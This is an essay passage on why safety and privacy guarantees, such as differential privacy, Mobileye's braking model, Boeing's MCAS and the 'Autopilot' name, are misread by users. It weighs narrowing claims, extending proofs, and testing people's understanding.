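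A name alone can also mislead people. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. Of these drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The figure was 33% or less for each of the other four systems.

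### Three remedies

A developer who finds that readers expect too much from a guarantee can narrow the claim to what the proof covers, extend the proof to cover what readers expect, or try to change their expectations.

Narrowing the claim is easy. Mobileye could write that its car will not hit the car in front if it detects that car in time and the other driver brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A regulator could then dispute the 10 m/s² limit. But an accurate statement can still mislead people about things it leaves out. Cummings and colleagues tested one description that contained little more than the true statement that differential privacy adds noise to data. It still roughly doubled the odds that people would rule out disclosure to hackers, analysts and other organisations. Conditions also get lost when other people repeat a claim, as in the headline about the proofs for 123 software libraries.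 A narrow claim works better if it includes a sentence, such as "our staff can see your answers", that contradicts the most likely misreading.

Changing the system so that the proof covers more cases also helps people who never read the claim. An organisation could switch from the central to the local model, which would prevent all six disclosures, but its results would be less accurate. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question with *ε* = 0.5. In the central model, the noise typically changes the total by about 3. If each person's device adds the same kind of noise separately, the typical change is about 280, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of people. An error that large may be acceptable for a national poll but not for a small town's census.

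Boeing also changed MCAS after the crashes. When the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, the system compared two sensors, activated only once for each steep angle, and could no longer overpower a pilot who pulled back on the control column. These changes made the aircraft safer even with a crew that takes ten seconds to respond. RSS cannot be fully extended in this way, because no car can avoid every crash.

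The evidence that explanations can change people's expectations is mixed. *Models Matter* (2024) tested new explanations of the central and local models on 698 people. Labels that listed the consequences, such as who could see the data, were promising, but explaining only how the method works was not enough. Experts may want different labels from everyone else. The specialists interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) agreed that a label should include *ε* and related parameters, which mean little to most people unless they are explained as odds.

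Information is also a less reliable safeguard when people have to act on it under stress. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of the fault to their manuals and tell pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was already hard to control and they apparently turned it back on. The instructions were correct, but they weren't enough because the design required pilots to respond quickly and exactly.

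Developers should therefore extend the proof wherever practical, especially when a misunderstanding could kill someone. They should also state what the proof doesn't cover and test whether readers understand this. If the guarantee depends on operators, the test should include the alarms and distractions of a real emergency.

A simple test can show whether users misread a guarantee. The developer of the braking car could show 60 customers the sentence "stops for stationary obstacles that come into view at 40 m" and ask what happens if a pedestrian steps out at 15 m. If none of them thinks the car will stop, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar customers would make that mistake. If 20 of them think it will, the developer needs to make the sentence clearer or the car slower.
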